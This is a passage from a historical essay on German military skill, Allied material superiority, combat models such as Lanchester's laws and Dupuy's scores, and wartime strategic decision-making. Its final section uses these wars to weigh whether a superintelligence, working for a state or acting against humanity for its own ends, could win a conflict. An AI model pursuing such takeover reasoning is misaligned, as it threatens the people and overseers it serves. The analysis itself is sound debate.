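German influence on American doctrine revived after the Vietnam War, when the US Army turned back to stopping a larger Soviet force in Germany. General William DePuy, who directed the 1976 edition of the manual, had fought the Germans in Normandy and admired their tactics. In 1980 he took part in a war game with two German generals, Hermann Balck and Friedrich von Mellenthin, who had come to the United States to explain how they had fought the Red Army. The 1982 edition stressed manoeuvre, initiative and mission command, much as German officers had long recommended.

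American officers particularly liked to study Balck's battles on the river Chir in December 1942, where his one armoured division repeatedly beat larger Soviet forces. The battles were an excellent example of tactics, but they could not save the German army that the Soviets had surrounded at Stalingrad.

German methods had become a standard of quality. In 1984 the strategist Edward Luttwak described even the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan as "very much in the German style: elegant, full of risks, and most profitable". The Soviet Union withdrew five years later without having won. The historian Robert Citino traced the American victory over Iraq in 1991 back to the Schlieffen Plan. Gross, who quotes them both, asks why anyone should still build on a doctrine with which Germany lost two world wars. He also doubts that it was distinctively German, since speed, surprise and encirclement appear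 in the doctrine of most armies, including the Soviet one.

In 1951 the American general Orvil Anderson warned the Air War College about the danger of learning from veterans. If you learn only from experience, he said, "you can have any damn lesson you want".

### What the wartime evidence supports

Evidence other than the memoirs supports much of the army's reputation. Soviet figures published in the 1990s put permanent losses in the fighting around Kiev in 1941 at more than 600,000 men, so the Germans did not invent the scale of that victory. DePuy's respect for German infantry came from fighting against it. The French command's slowness in 1940 and the better German use of radio are also well documented. After beating Poland, the army showed its willingness to criticise itself by spending the winter correcting its faults.

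Most of this is evidence of tactical skill, which Gross also considers the army's strength. But this skill varied between units, because Germany had expanded its army so fast after 1935 that it could train and equip only selected units to a high standard. These units led the attacks, while most of the infantry followed on foot.

The skill also faded as the war went on. Officer training had deteriorated so much by the end that Gross doubts whether subordinates could still use the freedom the doctrine gave them. On 29 March 1945 Field Marshal Walter Model, whose army group was about to be surrounded in the Ruhr, wrote to his commanders that they could not win the war "with calculations" and that what counted was the will to win and the belief in victory.

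## How far fighting skill can make up for fewer resources

The wartime evidence of German tactical skill is good enough to raise the question of how large a material disadvantage such skill could overcome. Economic historians have measured the disadvantage in both wars fairly well, but the skill has proved much harder to measure.

### The balance in the First World War

Broadberry and Harrison (2005), in *The Economics of World War I*, compare the Allies with the Central Powers (Germany, Austria-Hungary and their partners) using 1913 figures for population and annual economic output (GDP).

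| Allies to Central Powers | Population, with colonies | Output, with colonies | Population, great powers only | Output, great powers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1914 | 5.2:1 | 2.9:1 | 2.2:1 | 1.8:1 |
| November 1916 | 5.5:1 | 3.2:1 | 2.2:1 | 1.8:1 |
| November 1918 | 8.2:1 | 4.6:1 | 1.6:1 | 2.5:1 |

The columns for the great powers alone are the better guide. Britain's colonies, excluding the self-governing dominions, had eight times Britain's population and slightly higher output, but most of that output went to keeping their own inhabitants alive. The last row shows the effect of the Allies losing Russia and gaining the United States in 1917.

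The gap widened during the war. By 1918 British and American output was 13 to 15 per cent above the 1913 level, while Germany's had fallen by 18 per cent and Austria's by 27. Broadberry and Harrison attribute much of this decline to farming. The army took men and horses off the land, and factories stopped making the cloth and tools that peasants wanted to buy. Peasants had little reason to sell their food, and governments weakened the incentive further by holding prices down. Britain, which imported much of its food, paid its farmers more, and they increased production.

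The Central Powers did better in arms production than these figures suggest. According to Harrison's *Why the Rich Won* (2004), Germany and Austria-Hungary made 82,400 guns, compared with the main Allies' 59,900, and almost as many rifles as the Allies. But the Allies made twice as many machine guns, 2.6 times as many aircraft, and 8,919 tanks to the Central Powers' 100. They also mobilised 41 million men, compared with the Central Powers' 25.6 million.

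### The balance in the Second World War

According to Record's monograph for the Strategic Studies Institute, the Allies in the Second World War had 2.7 times the population of the Axis, and their output was never less than twice as large. Both ratios match Harrison's tables in *The economics of World War II* (1998). The population ratio is for 1938 and compares Britain, France, their empires and their eastern allies with Germany, Italy and Japan. By 1942 Axis conquests had reduced it to 1.9 to 1, or 1.2 to 1 without China. The output ratio counts the United States and the Soviet Union as Allies from the beginning, although neither was fighting Germany before June 1941. In 1941 Britain without its empire produced less than half as much as Germany, Austria, Italy and occupied France combined.

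The table gives Harrison's figures starting in 1941, the year the Soviet Union and the United States joined the war. The weapons totals are the sums of his figures for each country. The 1941 totals include only six months of Soviet production and one month of American production. The tank totals leave out Italy, which built about 3,000 tanks in the whole war.

| | Output, Allies to Axis | Output, Soviet Union to Germany | Men under arms (millions), Allies / Axis | Combat aircraft (thousands), Allies / Axis | Tanks (thousands), Allies / Axis |
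|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 2.0:1 | 0.9:1 | 12.1 / 13.0 | 22.8 / 15.1 | 10.5 / 4.8 |
| 1942 | 2.1:1 | 0.7:1 | 19.4 / 15.1 | 64.3 / 20.7 | 60.0 / 7.4 |
| 1943 | 2.3:1 | 0.7:1 | 25.6 / 17.0 | 105.2 / 34.7 | 70.1 / 11.5 |
| 1944 | 3.1:1 | 0.8:1 | 28.6 / 14.8 | 130.0 / 55.1 | 54.1 / 18.7 |

The gap in resources was widest in oil. The Allies controlled access to almost all of the world's known reserves, and the United States alone pumped more than half of the world's supply.

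Conquest added less to the Axis's resources than prewar figures suggest, because output fell wherever the Axis powers took over. Using the prewar output of all the territory each side held in 1942, Harrison finds an Allied lead of only 1.3 to 1, or 1.1 to 1 without China. But Germany, which had invaded the Soviet Union partly for food, got as much food from France as from all the Soviet land it occupied. Meanwhile, American output grew by 56 per cent between 1940 and 1945 on Harrison's figures, or by 72 per cent according to CEPR's *The Economics of the Second World War*.

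The Soviet Union is the hardest case for predicting the outcome of wars from economic output. In 1942 its economy was about two-thirds the size of Germany's, and each country spent a little over 60 per cent of its output on the war. Yet Soviet factories built four times as many tanks and nearly twice as many aircraft. They mass-produced a few standard models, whereas German industry relied on skilled craftsmen and kept changing its designs. Allied aid also helped. Harrison admits that, by every precedent, a country this poor should have collapsed under the German attack of 1941.

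### Lanchester's two laws

During the First World War Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published two simple models of how numbers and skill combine in a battle.

Lanchester's linear law describes hand-to-hand fighting, in which a battle is a series of duels. If 1,000 men fight 500 equally good ones, each side loses a man for every man it kills, and the larger side finishes with 500. Under this law, a force's strength is its numbers multiplied by its skill.

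The square law describes fighting with aimed fire, in which every soldier can shoot at any enemy. The larger force then has two advantages, since it fires more shots and each of its men attracts fewer. Let A and B be the numbers on each side, and a and b the rates at which one soldier on each side puts enemies out of action. Then

dB/dt = −aA and dA/dt = −bB

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the fight. The two forces are evenly matched when aA² = bB², so a force's strength is its skill multiplied by the square of its numbers. Under this law, the 1,000 men who fight 500 have √(1,000² − 500²), or about 866, men left at the end.

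Suppose now that one army is 25 per cent better man for man. Under the linear law, the enemy needs 25 per cent more men to match it. Under the square law he needs √1.25, or about 1.12 times as many, which is only 12 per cent more. Larger gaps in numbers are much harder to make up:

| Enemy's lead in numbers | Skill needed to match it, linear law | Skill needed to match it, square law |
|---|---|---|
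| 1.12:1 | 1.12 times | 1.25 times |
| 1.5:1 | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| 2:1 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 3:1 | 3 times | 9 times |

In Lanchester's own example, as the economist Thayer Watkins explains it, one machine-gunner is worth sixteen riflemen. An army would need 250 such gunners to replace 1,000 riflemen, although simple division suggests 63.

By the same arithmetic, a smaller army can win if it fights the enemy one part at a time. A force of 1,000 men loses to 1,200 equally good ones if it meets them all at once, but if it catches them in two separate groups of 600, it beats the first with 800 men left and the second with about 529 left. Good generals can gain more by choosing where and when to fight than their soldiers can by shooting straighter. At Sedan in 1940, the Germans had three times as many men as the French defenders, though the Allies had more divisions overall.

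Both laws leave out most of what happens in a real battle, including terrain, supply, reinforcements and surprise. They also assume that both sides fight to the last man, whereas real units usually break or withdraw long before that. When soldiers hide and artillery fires blindly into an area, it hits more men if more are there, so the linear law applies again even though the weapons are modern. Ships on the open sea fit the square law's assumptions better, and MacKay, Price and Wood use it to study the Battle of Jutland in 1916, including the choice between building better warships and building more of them. Neither law describes a whole war, in which the side with more factories and recruits can replace its losses between battles.

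### Dupuy's scores

Trevor Dupuy, a retired American colonel, tried to measure skill from the records of actual battles. Dupuy (1997), in *Technology and the Human Factor in War*, sets out his method:

1. He estimated each side's theoretical power from its numbers and weapons, with adjustments for circumstances such as a defensive position.
2. He scored what each side achieved, from its casualties, the ground it gained or held, and whether it accomplished its mission.
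3. He divided the ratio of the results by the ratio of theoretical power, and called the answer the relative combat effectiveness value.

Dupuy's example is the American Civil War battle of Antietam in 1862, where 39,000 Confederates faced 89,000 Union troops. Allowing for the Confederates' defensive position, he put their theoretical power at 0.71 times the Union army's. They did 1.16 times as well as the Union army, which is 1.63 times the ratio implied by their theoretical power (1.16 ÷ 0.71).

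For the battles in Italy and north-west Europe from September 1943 to January 1945, Trevor Dupuy calculated an average German combat effectiveness score of about 1.2 against the Western Allies, so 100 Germans were worth about 120 British or American soldiers. The Dupuy Institute's *Their Wehrmacht was Better than our Army* (2020) quotes his claim that, man for man, the Germans inflicted about 50 per cent more casualties than they suffered "under all circumstances", whether they were attacking or defending, winning or losing. For one German armoured corps at Kursk in July 1943, he calculated a score of 2.4 against the Soviets.

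Dupuy's two figures for the west are linked by his rule of thumb that the casualty exchange is roughly the square of the effectiveness score. Under the square law, too, a force must be 44 percent deadlier man for man to match an enemy only 20 percent larger.

The score's main weakness is that it is a residual, so it includes whatever the estimate of theoretical power left out. For Antietam, Dupuy assumed that the two sides' soldiers were equally good and attributed the whole difference to Robert E. Lee's generalship. For the Second World War, he attributed it to the quality of the troops. The formula cannot separate the effects of generalship from those of troop quality, or either from errors in the data.

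Dupuy's data contained serious mistakes. Niklas Zetterling (1997), in *CEV Calculations in Italy, 1943*, checked the Italian battles of September and October 1943 against German archives and found that Dupuy's database gave the Germans roughly twice the artillery they had. Near Salerno it credited one armoured division with the support of more than five extra artillery battalions, though a German map showed only one such unit south of Rome. Getting the same results with fewer guns implies better troops, so Zetterling raised the German score from 1.2–1.3 to 1.4–1.5. He also objected to scoring units on whether they accomplished their missions, because a good division may receive impossible orders.

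John Sloan Brown, an American officer, thought Dupuy's estimate of the German advantage was too high. In an appendix to *Draftee Division* (1986), his history of the 88th Infantry Division, he criticised what he called the "mythos of Wehrmacht superiority". He argued that Dupuy's sample matched too many of Germany's best divisions against ordinary American ones, and that the weights in the formula were largely a matter of judgement. The 88th was made up almost entirely of conscripts, yet in its first major battle, in May 1944, it helped break the main German line south of Rome. Brown was not a neutral judge, since his grandfather had commanded the division and his father had served in it. But his point about the sample has some support from Zetterling, who thought the German advantage was larger than Dupuy did, yet noted that nearly all the German divisions in southern Italy in autumn 1943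 were mechanised or parachute troops. The historian Shawn Woodford, commenting on Zetterling's article, adds that Dupuy's American critics did not contest his finding that the Germans were better than the British and the Soviets.

A German lead of 20 to 50 per cent in the fighting units he studied therefore seems plausible, but the figure is a poor guide to the whole army and leaves out the support behind those units. In July 1944 the Americans had about 45,000 men in France for every division there, while the German Seventh Army had about 14,400 per division. Much of the American strength was in separate artillery and tank units and the services that supplied them. American howitzers in Normandy fired about twice as many shells a day as German ones had in Russia.

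The eastern front shows that such a score may be a poor guide to the outcome of a campaign. If every German had been worth 2.4 Soviet soldiers, the Soviet lead in men in 1943, about 1.4 to 1 on Harrison's figures, should have led to a Soviet defeat. The Soviets had at least twice as many of most weapons, which explains part of the difference, and an attacking armoured corps was far better than the average German unit. The Soviets also kept a whole army group in reserve behind Kursk and sent it in when the Germans had nothing comparable left. Harrison concludes that the Red Army needed a smaller numerical lead to beat Germany than the Western Allies did, which is hard to reconcile with Dupuy's scores. But Dupuy counted Soviet losses in each battle, while Harrison looked at whether the Soviets won the war despite those losses.

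### How armies use what they have

In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that the way armies use their forces matters more than numbers or technology. He found that the usual measures of material strength, such as population, output and military spending, predict the winners of twentieth-century wars little better than a coin toss. In his view, success depends on a set of methods that armies had developed by 1918 for surviving modern firepower. Attackers use cover, spread out, move in small groups and keep the defenders' heads down with supporting fire. Defenders arrange their positions in depth and keep reserves for a counter-attack.

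One of his cases is the German offensive of March 1918, which broke through although the two sides' total forces on the Western Front were close to equal. Another is Operation Goodwood in July 1944, when the British attacked near Caen with three armoured divisions and an enormous air bombardment. The German defence was deep, and the British tanks advanced over open ground with too little infantry. The British lost hundreds of tanks and did not break through.

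The 1918 case is weaker than it looks, because the British Fifth Army was thinly spread and the Germans had more men at the point of attack. Goodwood is better evidence that an army with more material can fail against good methods. It also shows the limits of those methods, since the British could replace their lost tanks quickly and the Germans still lost Normandy. Biddle's theory is mainly about battles, and both sides could learn the methods it describes.

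### Whether resources decided the outcome

The strategist Colin Gray, quoted in Record's Strategic Studies Institute monograph, thinks Japan could never have won its war against the United States. The historian MacGregor Knox thinks the imbalance doomed the whole Axis unless Britain or the United States showed "improbable levels of incompetence or irresolution". He dates this from Hitler's failure to destroy the Soviet Union, the attack on Pearl Harbor and the German declaration of war on the United States, rather than from the outbreak of war in 1939.

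Richard Overy argues in *Why the Allies Won* that the Allies first had to learn to fight. He writes that in early 1942 no rational man would have guessed how the war would end. In his view, the Allies won because they combined their material superiority with a great improvement in their forces. He also criticised Harrison's work on the Second World War for giving no role to moral, political, technical and organisational factors.

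Broadberry and Harrison reply that these factors mattered but tended to even out. An army that was losing because of poor organisation or morale usually fixed the problem if it had the resources and enough time, but it could not fix a lack of resources in the same way. They point to March 1918, when the German breakthrough frightened the Allies into accepting a single commander. Harrison adds that superior resources let the Allies survive bad decisions such as Gallipoli, the failed landing in Turkey in 1915, while the Axis could not recover from Stalingrad.

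This answer works well for Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, which all had time to learn. France had plenty of tanks, guns and allies in 1940 but did not have that time. Harrison accepts that resources decide a war only once the first attack has failed. Whether it fails depends partly on how well each side fights and partly on geography. Britain had the Channel, and the Soviet Union had a thousand kilometres of territory to give up. The more skilful side therefore has its best chance at the beginning, and that chance shrinks as the enemy mobilises and learns.

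Phillips Payson O'Brien's *How the War Was Won* (2015) gives skill in land battles even less weight. He argues that the major powers, apart from the Soviet Union, put most of their arms production into aircraft, ships and the weapons to fight them. British and American forces then cut off raw materials before German and Japanese factories could build weapons, disrupted production by bombing, and destroyed finished weapons on the way to the front. Japan's loss of its merchant fleet fits this argument well, as do the figures for German tanks. Germany built 10,700 tanks and self-propelled guns in 1943, or almost 900 a month, so the several hundred it might lose in a great battle amounted to less than a month's production.

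But battles also killed trained men faster than Germany could replace them, and won back the occupied land that supplied it. The dispute is partly about where German weapons went. Harrison assigns two-thirds of German ground and air munitions to the eastern front, while O'Brien thinks the air and sea war against Britain and the United States consumed far more than such estimates allow. Even if O'Brien is right, Overy's point still applies, because the Allies had to learn to protect convoys and escort bombers deep into Germany before their aircraft and ships could do this damage.

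### If Germany had stopped in May 1941

Germany might have avoided some of the imbalance in resources if Hitler had stopped in May 1941, as Record suggests he could have. In the Strategic Studies Institute monograph, Record argues that without wars against the Soviet Union and the United States, Germany might have had enough spare forces to drive the British out of Gibraltar, Malta, Cyprus and Suez. He thinks even Churchill would then probably have accepted German control of the continent in return for keeping the rest of the empire. Adam Tooze agrees at least that Germany would have done better to go on the defensive after beating France and make the British and Americans bomb their way back.

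Douglas Peifer's doubts rest partly on Roosevelt's wish to enter the war and on the coming American atomic bomb. He also points out that Germany was less able to invade Britain than in 1940, that Spain would not agree to an attack on Gibraltar, and that Britain was outproducing Germany. Harrison's figures support the point about production. In 1941 Britain built 13,200 combat aircraft to Germany's 8,400, and 4,800 tanks to Germany's 3,800.

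Even without the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States produced about twice as much in 1941 as Germany, Austria, Italy and occupied France. But they would have had to ship their forces across the sea and land them against a German army that was not fighting in Russia. They would also have lacked the Soviet troops, who made up 11.9 million of the 25.6 million men in the main Allied forces in 1943. Peifer gives good reasons to think Germany could not have forced Britain to make peace, but Britain and the United States would have struggled to defeat Germany before they had the atomic bomb.

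Record concedes that Hitler could hardly have chosen this course, because conquering the east was central to his beliefs. But it would have spared Germany much of the imbalance that Gray and Knox describe. In early 1941, the Axis powers at war with Britain had about twice Britain's home output. By the end of that year, Germany and Japan had attacked or declared war on the Soviet Union and the United States, and the Axis faced a coalition with twice its output.

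## How Germany, Japan and the Allies made strategic decisions

Germany and Japan brought that coalition on themselves within six months, through three decisions that no enemy forced on them. Many historians blame the way the two states made such decisions. Testing this explanation requires asking who supplied the facts, who decided and who could object, both in those two states and among the winners.

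### Imperial Germany

Under Germany's constitution of 1871, only the emperor linked the army, the navy and the government. The chancellor ran policy but had almost no say over the armed forces. Within the Prussian army, the General Staff planned campaigns, the War Ministry set the army's size and equipment, and the emperor's Military Cabinet handled appointments. The navy had its own command.

In Millett and Murray's *On The Effectiveness Of Military Institutions*, Herwig calls this structure "a nightmare". Nearly fifty officers had the right to see the emperor in person, so rivals could put their cases to him separately. Wilhelm II dissolved the only joint planning commission of generals and admirals in 1897 and never replaced it.

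Schlieffen wrote his 1905 memorandum almost alone. He distrusted the Austrians so much that he had virtually ended contact with their General Staff years before. In an essay for Millett and Murray, the American historian Russell Weigley notes that German planners never considered whether the navy might hinder British troops crossing the Channel. According to 1914-1918-online's *Civilian and Military Power (Germany)* (2020), Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg knew that the army would march through Belgium, but Moltke hid the planned surprise attack on Liège from him. He therefore negotiated in July 1914 without knowing how few days he had.

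Kaiser Wilhelm II coordinated German strategy badly. On 25 July 1914 he ordered the navy to bombard two Russian bases, but his subordinates ignored the order (1914-1918-online, *Wilhelm II, German Emperor*, 2016). Within weeks of the war's start, the generals had shut him out of operational decisions (1914-1918-online, *General Headquarters Germany*). He kept control of senior appointments and the fleet.

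Germany's system could still produce a sensible decision. In January 1916 the army and navy agreed that civilians should have no say in submarine warfare. Bethmann Hollweg, the chancellor, objected that sinking ships without warning would bring the United States into the war, and in April the emperor sided with him. Tirpitz, the navy minister, lost his post that spring after manipulating the figures for available submarines.

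By January 1917 the emperor had changed sides. Bethmann Hollweg had weakened his position by helping to bring Hindenburg and Ludendorff to power and then telling them that their military assessment would be essential to the submarine decision. A chancellor could object only as long as the emperor protected him, and the emperor now needed the generals more than they needed him. In July they threatened to resign unless Bethmann Hollweg left office, and he resigned.

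### Hitler's rival commands

Hitler ended the separation between political and military leadership by taking control of both. In February 1938 he abolished the post of war minister and took direct command of the armed forces. He created a new staff, the armed forces' high command (OKW), to serve him. The army, navy and air force kept their own high commands, and the cabinet stopped meeting.

The OKW did not control the three services in practice. Hermann Göring, who led the air force, also directed much of the economy and dealt with Hitler directly. The SS raised its own divisions. From 1942 the army's high command ran the eastern front and the OKW ran most of the others, so the two staffs competed for the same troops. Only Hitler could settle their disputes, and from December 1941 he was also commander-in-chief of the army.

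Arms production worked in much the same way. According to Earl Ziemke, another contributor to Millett and Murray, Hitler cut one service's programme to advance another's as the war's immediate needs changed. Many agencies competed over the economy until Hitler backed Albert Speer, whom he made munitions minister in February 1942. Speer then dismantled the economic office run by Georg Thomas, his most likely rival, who had written the warnings about the Soviet campaign.

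Senior officers could object to Hitler, as Raeder did over the Soviet Union, but they usually did so one service at a time. When Hitler announced on 31 July 1940 that he would attack the Soviet Union, none of the generals present disagreed. The navy and air force complained that the campaign would take industrial capacity from the war against Britain, but their objection was more about their share of production than about the chance of winning. No committee was responsible for comparing the navy's doubts with the army's confidence.

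### Japan's two armed services

Japan had the opposite problem, because nobody could give orders to both services. The army and navy each had direct access to the emperor, who was expected to approve what they had agreed. The prime minister and his cabinet had no right to consider strategy. The war and navy ministers had to be senior serving officers, so either service could bring down a government by withdrawing its minister. The army did this to Mitsumasa Yonai's cabinet in 1940. In his chapter on Japan for Millett and Murray, Alvin Coox reports that a former war minister, when asked what influence parliament had on military administration, in effect answered "nil".

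Japan's Planning Board, which supplied economic facts to the leaders, formally belonged to the cabinet but in practice served the military. At budget talks, army and navy officers tried to sound each other out. One army insider recalled that they got caught up in "the ideology of parity", the idea that neither service could accept less than the other. The rivalry grew so extreme that the army built its own submarines to supply its island garrisons.

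Japan's army and navy both had to agree on strategy, so their strategy papers often combined what each wanted, as at the conferences of 1941. Tojo was prime minister and war minister, but he never controlled the navy. Ziemke points out that Tojo was the only war leader who owed his position to the military and the least successful at dominating it. In August 1945, after two atomic bombs and a Soviet attack, the six men who directed the war were still split three to three over the terms of surrender, and the emperor had to decide.

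### An alliance without a common plan

Germany, Italy and Japan signed the Tripartite Pact in September 1940. To deter the United States, each promised to help if a power not yet at war attacked one of the others. The pact did not give them a working joint staff or a shared plan.

In the spring of 1941 Hitler ordered his staff not to tell the Japanese about the coming invasion of the Soviet Union. The Japanese foreign minister, Yosuke Matsuoka, visited Berlin and then stopped in Moscow, where he signed a neutrality pact with Stalin on 13 April. Germany attacked ten weeks later. Ziemke writes that the attack surprised the Japanese government more than it did the British or American government. Matsuoka now wanted to break his pact and attack the Soviet Union from the east. The navy insisted on advancing south, and the army eventually agreed.

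Japan then stayed neutral towards the Soviet Union until August 1945. Stalin could move divisions from Siberia to Moscow, and about half of the American supplies for the Soviet Union crossed the Pacific in Soviet ships that the Japanese left alone. A joint German-Japanese staff might not have prevented this, because better communication would have shown the two countries sooner that they had different aims but would not have changed those aims. Japan needed oil from the south, and its army had reason to be wary of the Soviets after losing to them at Nomonhan in 1939.

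The Japanese did not tell Hitler about the attack on Pearl Harbor in advance either. The pact did not oblige him to join in, since Japan was the attacker, but he declared war on the United States on 11 December 1941. Knox, quoted in the Strategic Studies Institute monograph, calls the declaration "wholly eccentric". Ziemke thinks it threw away the one advantage Germany could have gained from Pearl Harbor, a large diversion of American forces to the Pacific.

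Hitler had reasons for declaring war on the United States. American warships were already escorting British convoys and had orders to fire on German submarines. He thought war with the United States was inevitable, and he wanted to keep Japan in the fight. On the day of the declaration, Japan promised not to make a separate peace. Roosevelt might well have brought the United States into the European war within months anyway, so the declaration may have harmed Germany less than Knox implies.

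The way Hitler made the decision is harder to defend. Walter Warlimont, a senior officer on the OKW's operations staff, recalled in his memoirs that his chief, Alfred Jodl, telephoned him after the declaration to ask for a study of whether the Americans would send their main forces to Europe or the Far East. Warlimont replied that the staff had never considered a war with the United States and had no data. Like other generals who wrote memoirs, Warlimont had a motive to blame Hitler, but his account also reflects badly on his own staff.

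In January 1942 the three Axis powers signed a military agreement that divided the world between them at longitude 70 degrees east, which crosses the western edge of India. They mostly fought separate wars on either side of it.

### The Combined Chiefs of Staff

The British and Americans set up the Combined Chiefs of Staff in the same weeks. It consisted of the heads of both countries' armed services and met in Washington, where a permanent British mission represented the British chiefs between the big conferences. Planners from both countries prepared papers for it. The chiefs argued until they agreed, instead of voting, and referred what they could not settle to Roosevelt and Churchill. They gave orders to a single commander in each theatre under their control, such as Dwight Eisenhower in north-west Europe, who led troops of both nations. The Soviet Union was not part of this system.

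Their longest dispute was about when to invade France. General George Marshall, the head of the US Army, wanted to concentrate on landing there as early as possible. The British preferred to wear Germany down first by blockade, bombing and attacks around the edges of its empire. In April 1942 Marshall went to London to propose a full invasion in the spring of 1943, with a smaller emergency landing in the autumn of 1942 if the Soviet Union seemed about to collapse. The British agreed in principle.

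In July the British rejected the 1942 landing. Most of the troops would have been British, there were too few landing craft, and they expected the Germans to destroy the force. Marshall and Admiral Ernest King, the head of the US Navy, proposed turning to the Pacific instead. Roosevelt asked to see their detailed plan at once. They had none ready, and he rejected the proposal. He sent both men to London with orders to agree on some operation against Germany that year. The British would still not cross the Channel, so the Allies chose French North Africa and landed there on 8 November 1942.

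Weigley thinks that Roosevelt had leaned towards North Africa since the previous winter, and that his support for Churchill decided the matter. The decision made an invasion of France in 1943 very unlikely. Marshall argued for one again at Casablanca in January 1943 and lost. By the end of that year the Americans were providing more of the forces, and at Tehran, with Stalin's backing, they secured a firm commitment to invade in 1944.

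The Allies may have been wrong not to land in France in 1943. Weigley sees a strong case for a landing that year, because the western armies could have used their superior mobility there instead of fighting through Italian mountains. But German submarines were still winning battles in the Atlantic in March 1943, and inexperienced American troops had just suffered a bad defeat in Tunisia. Even if the choice was wrong, the Allied system made each side defend its plan to officers who owed it no loyalty and could refuse to take part. Hitler's generals and Japan's admirals rarely had to do this. The system also allowed Marshall to keep his job after losing the argument and carry out the plan he had opposed.

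### The Millett and Murray ratings

Millett and Murray's *Military Effectiveness* (1988) is the most systematic attempt to grade the armed forces of this period. It covers seven powers in the First World War, the interwar years and the Second World War. According to Hann (2012), who reviewed the reissued edition, the contributors judged each case by three political criteria, seven strategic, six operational and seven tactical. The strategic criteria include whether achieving the military objectives would have secured the country's political goals, and whether the risks were in proportion to the stakes.

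The editors define effectiveness as turning available resources into fighting power. They refuse to use victory as the test, because it would make the Soviet army of 1939–40 more effective than the Finnish one. John Cushman, a retired American general, collected the contributors' grades:

| | Tactical | Operational |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, First World War | B | B, with an A at first |
| Germany, Second World War | A | B, with an A at first |
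| Japan, Second World War (early years) | B | B |
| United States, Second World War | B | A |
| Soviet Union, Second World War (eventually) | B | B |
| Britain, Second World War | D | C |

Germany received an F for political and strategic direction in both wars, and Cushman describes Japan's performance as failing too. He concludes that skill in battle was not enough.

The grades summarize expert opinion, and Cushman himself calls them highly subjective. Some contributors were reluctant to give any. They also knew who had lost, and it is difficult to give a country that ended in ruins a good mark for strategy. But they did not simply reward the winners, because Britain won both wars and *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography* sums up its marks in strategy and tactics as mostly Ds. If those marks are fair, poor strategy was not enough by itself to lose a war.

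The study's editors also use "political effectiveness" in an unusual sense, to mean a military's ability to obtain money, factories and men from its government. The Japanese services did well by this standard, since they took at least 60 per cent of government spending every year from 1937. Weigley argues that getting their way so easily made them complacent. A service could score well on this measure while leading its country into a war it could not win.

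### Whether bad organisation lost the wars

Stalin's system had fewer safeguards than any of the others. In June 1941 he dismissed repeated warnings of the German attack. By August he was head of the government, defence commissar and supreme commander, and chaired a committee whose decrees had the force of law. After the victory at Moscow he believed he could end the war before the summer, and his armies suffered disasters near Kharkov and in the Crimea in May and June 1942. He then allowed a retreat in the south and began to share strategic decisions with two generals, Georgi Zhukov and Alexander Vasilevsky, who later planned the counter-attack at Stalingrad.

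The formal structure had hardly changed. Stalin had started to listen, but he could stop again, and he partly did later when he kept both men away from Moscow. Hitler took over more of his generals' work as the war went on. But Stalin also had the space and reserves to survive his first mistakes while he learned. Probably no German leader could have survived errors as large as those of June 1941.

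Germany's record in the First World War is evidence against blaming Hitler alone for its strategic failures. HistoryNet's review of Kenneth Macksey's *Why the Germans Lose at War* argues that the General Staff ran that war without civilian interference and blundered as often as Hitler did. This is fair for 1918 but overstates the generals' freedom before 1917, because until then Bethmann Hollweg was still restricting submarine warfare. Weigley, drawing on the study's chapter about the Second World War, thinks Hitler and his professional soldiers shared the strategic failures about equally. In 1941 Hitler seems to have doubted sooner than some of his generals that the army could simply drive on into Moscow.

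The Allies had some of the same faults. The US Army and Navy insisted on separate shares of the Pacific war, which Ziemke considers wasteful. Weigley calls Churchill's long support for bombing German cities a major failure, because it achieved too little for a campaign that killed 55,573 aircrew and may have absorbed a third of Britain's war effort. But a leader who overruled his experts could also be right. In the summer of 1940, Roosevelt sent weapons to Britain against the advice of his military chiefs, who feared Britain was about to fall. According to the Hoover Institution, he accepted a weaker American position in the short term to strengthen the country's long-term interests, and the Lend-Lease supplies that followed became a major factor in the Allied victory.

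One way to separate the two kinds of error is to ask which decisions Germany or Japan would have made differently with a body like the Combined Chiefs but the same aims and beliefs.

Better coordination between political and military leaders would probably have changed some decisions. In 1914, a German chancellor who knew about the plan to seize Liège could have demanded more time for diplomacy, and a joint staff would have asked the navy about intercepting British troopships. Japan in 1941 is the most important case, because a single chief responsible for the whole war would have had to make the navy say whether Japan could win. But the army would still have refused to leave China, so Japan would still have been running out of oil.

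The invasion of the Soviet Union would probably have gone ahead even with better organisation, because Hitler wanted the land and people outside his staff also expected a quick victory. Better organisation might have limited the damage by bringing the supply experts' warnings to him in time. The submarine decision of 1917 is an intermediate case. Nobody had hidden the risk of war with the United States, but an independent staff might have tested Holtzendorff's forecast that Britain would give in first.

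Weigley emphasizes aims most, but he finds excessive ones on both sides. In the First World War, Britain set out to destroy German power, which in his view left the British army no alternative to years of attacks with heavy losses on the Western Front. In the Second, he thinks nearly every power wanted more than it could readily achieve. He makes a partial exception only for the United States, which was rich enough to pursue total victory and plan the postwar economy at the same time. On his account, an aim is excessive only relative to a country's means, so judging even the German and Japanese errors of aim requires considering their shortage of resources.

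## Which lessons apply to a superintelligence

The argument that the two world wars count against a superintelligence has five steps:

1. The German and Japanese armed forces fought more skilfully than most of their early opponents.
2. They lost anyway, because the enemy coalition had more people, factories and oil, and because friction and chance upset their plans.
3. A superintelligence would have the same kind of advantage, only more of it.
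4. It would face the same obstacles, a much richer enemy and an unpredictable world.
5. It would therefore probably lose too.

The argument is weaker if misjudgement was a major cause of defeat in both wars, because a superintelligence might judge better. It is also weaker if an AI could start with plenty of resources or acquire them quickly. Some writers have in mind a state that uses a superintelligence against other states, and others an AI that acts against humanity for its own ends. Germany more closely resembles the state, which would begin with an army and a tax base.

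### An AI and the gamble of 1940

Weisiger makes the strongest version of the argument in a November 2025 essay about a state with an AI whose general ability at least matches a human's. He accepts that the AI would make better and faster decisions than officers do, but argues that leaders who outwitted an equal opponent usually took risks that nobody could properly assess beforehand. His main example is the German attack through the Ardennes in 1940. An AI might have found Germany's best gamble, "but it could not change the reality that it would be a gamble".

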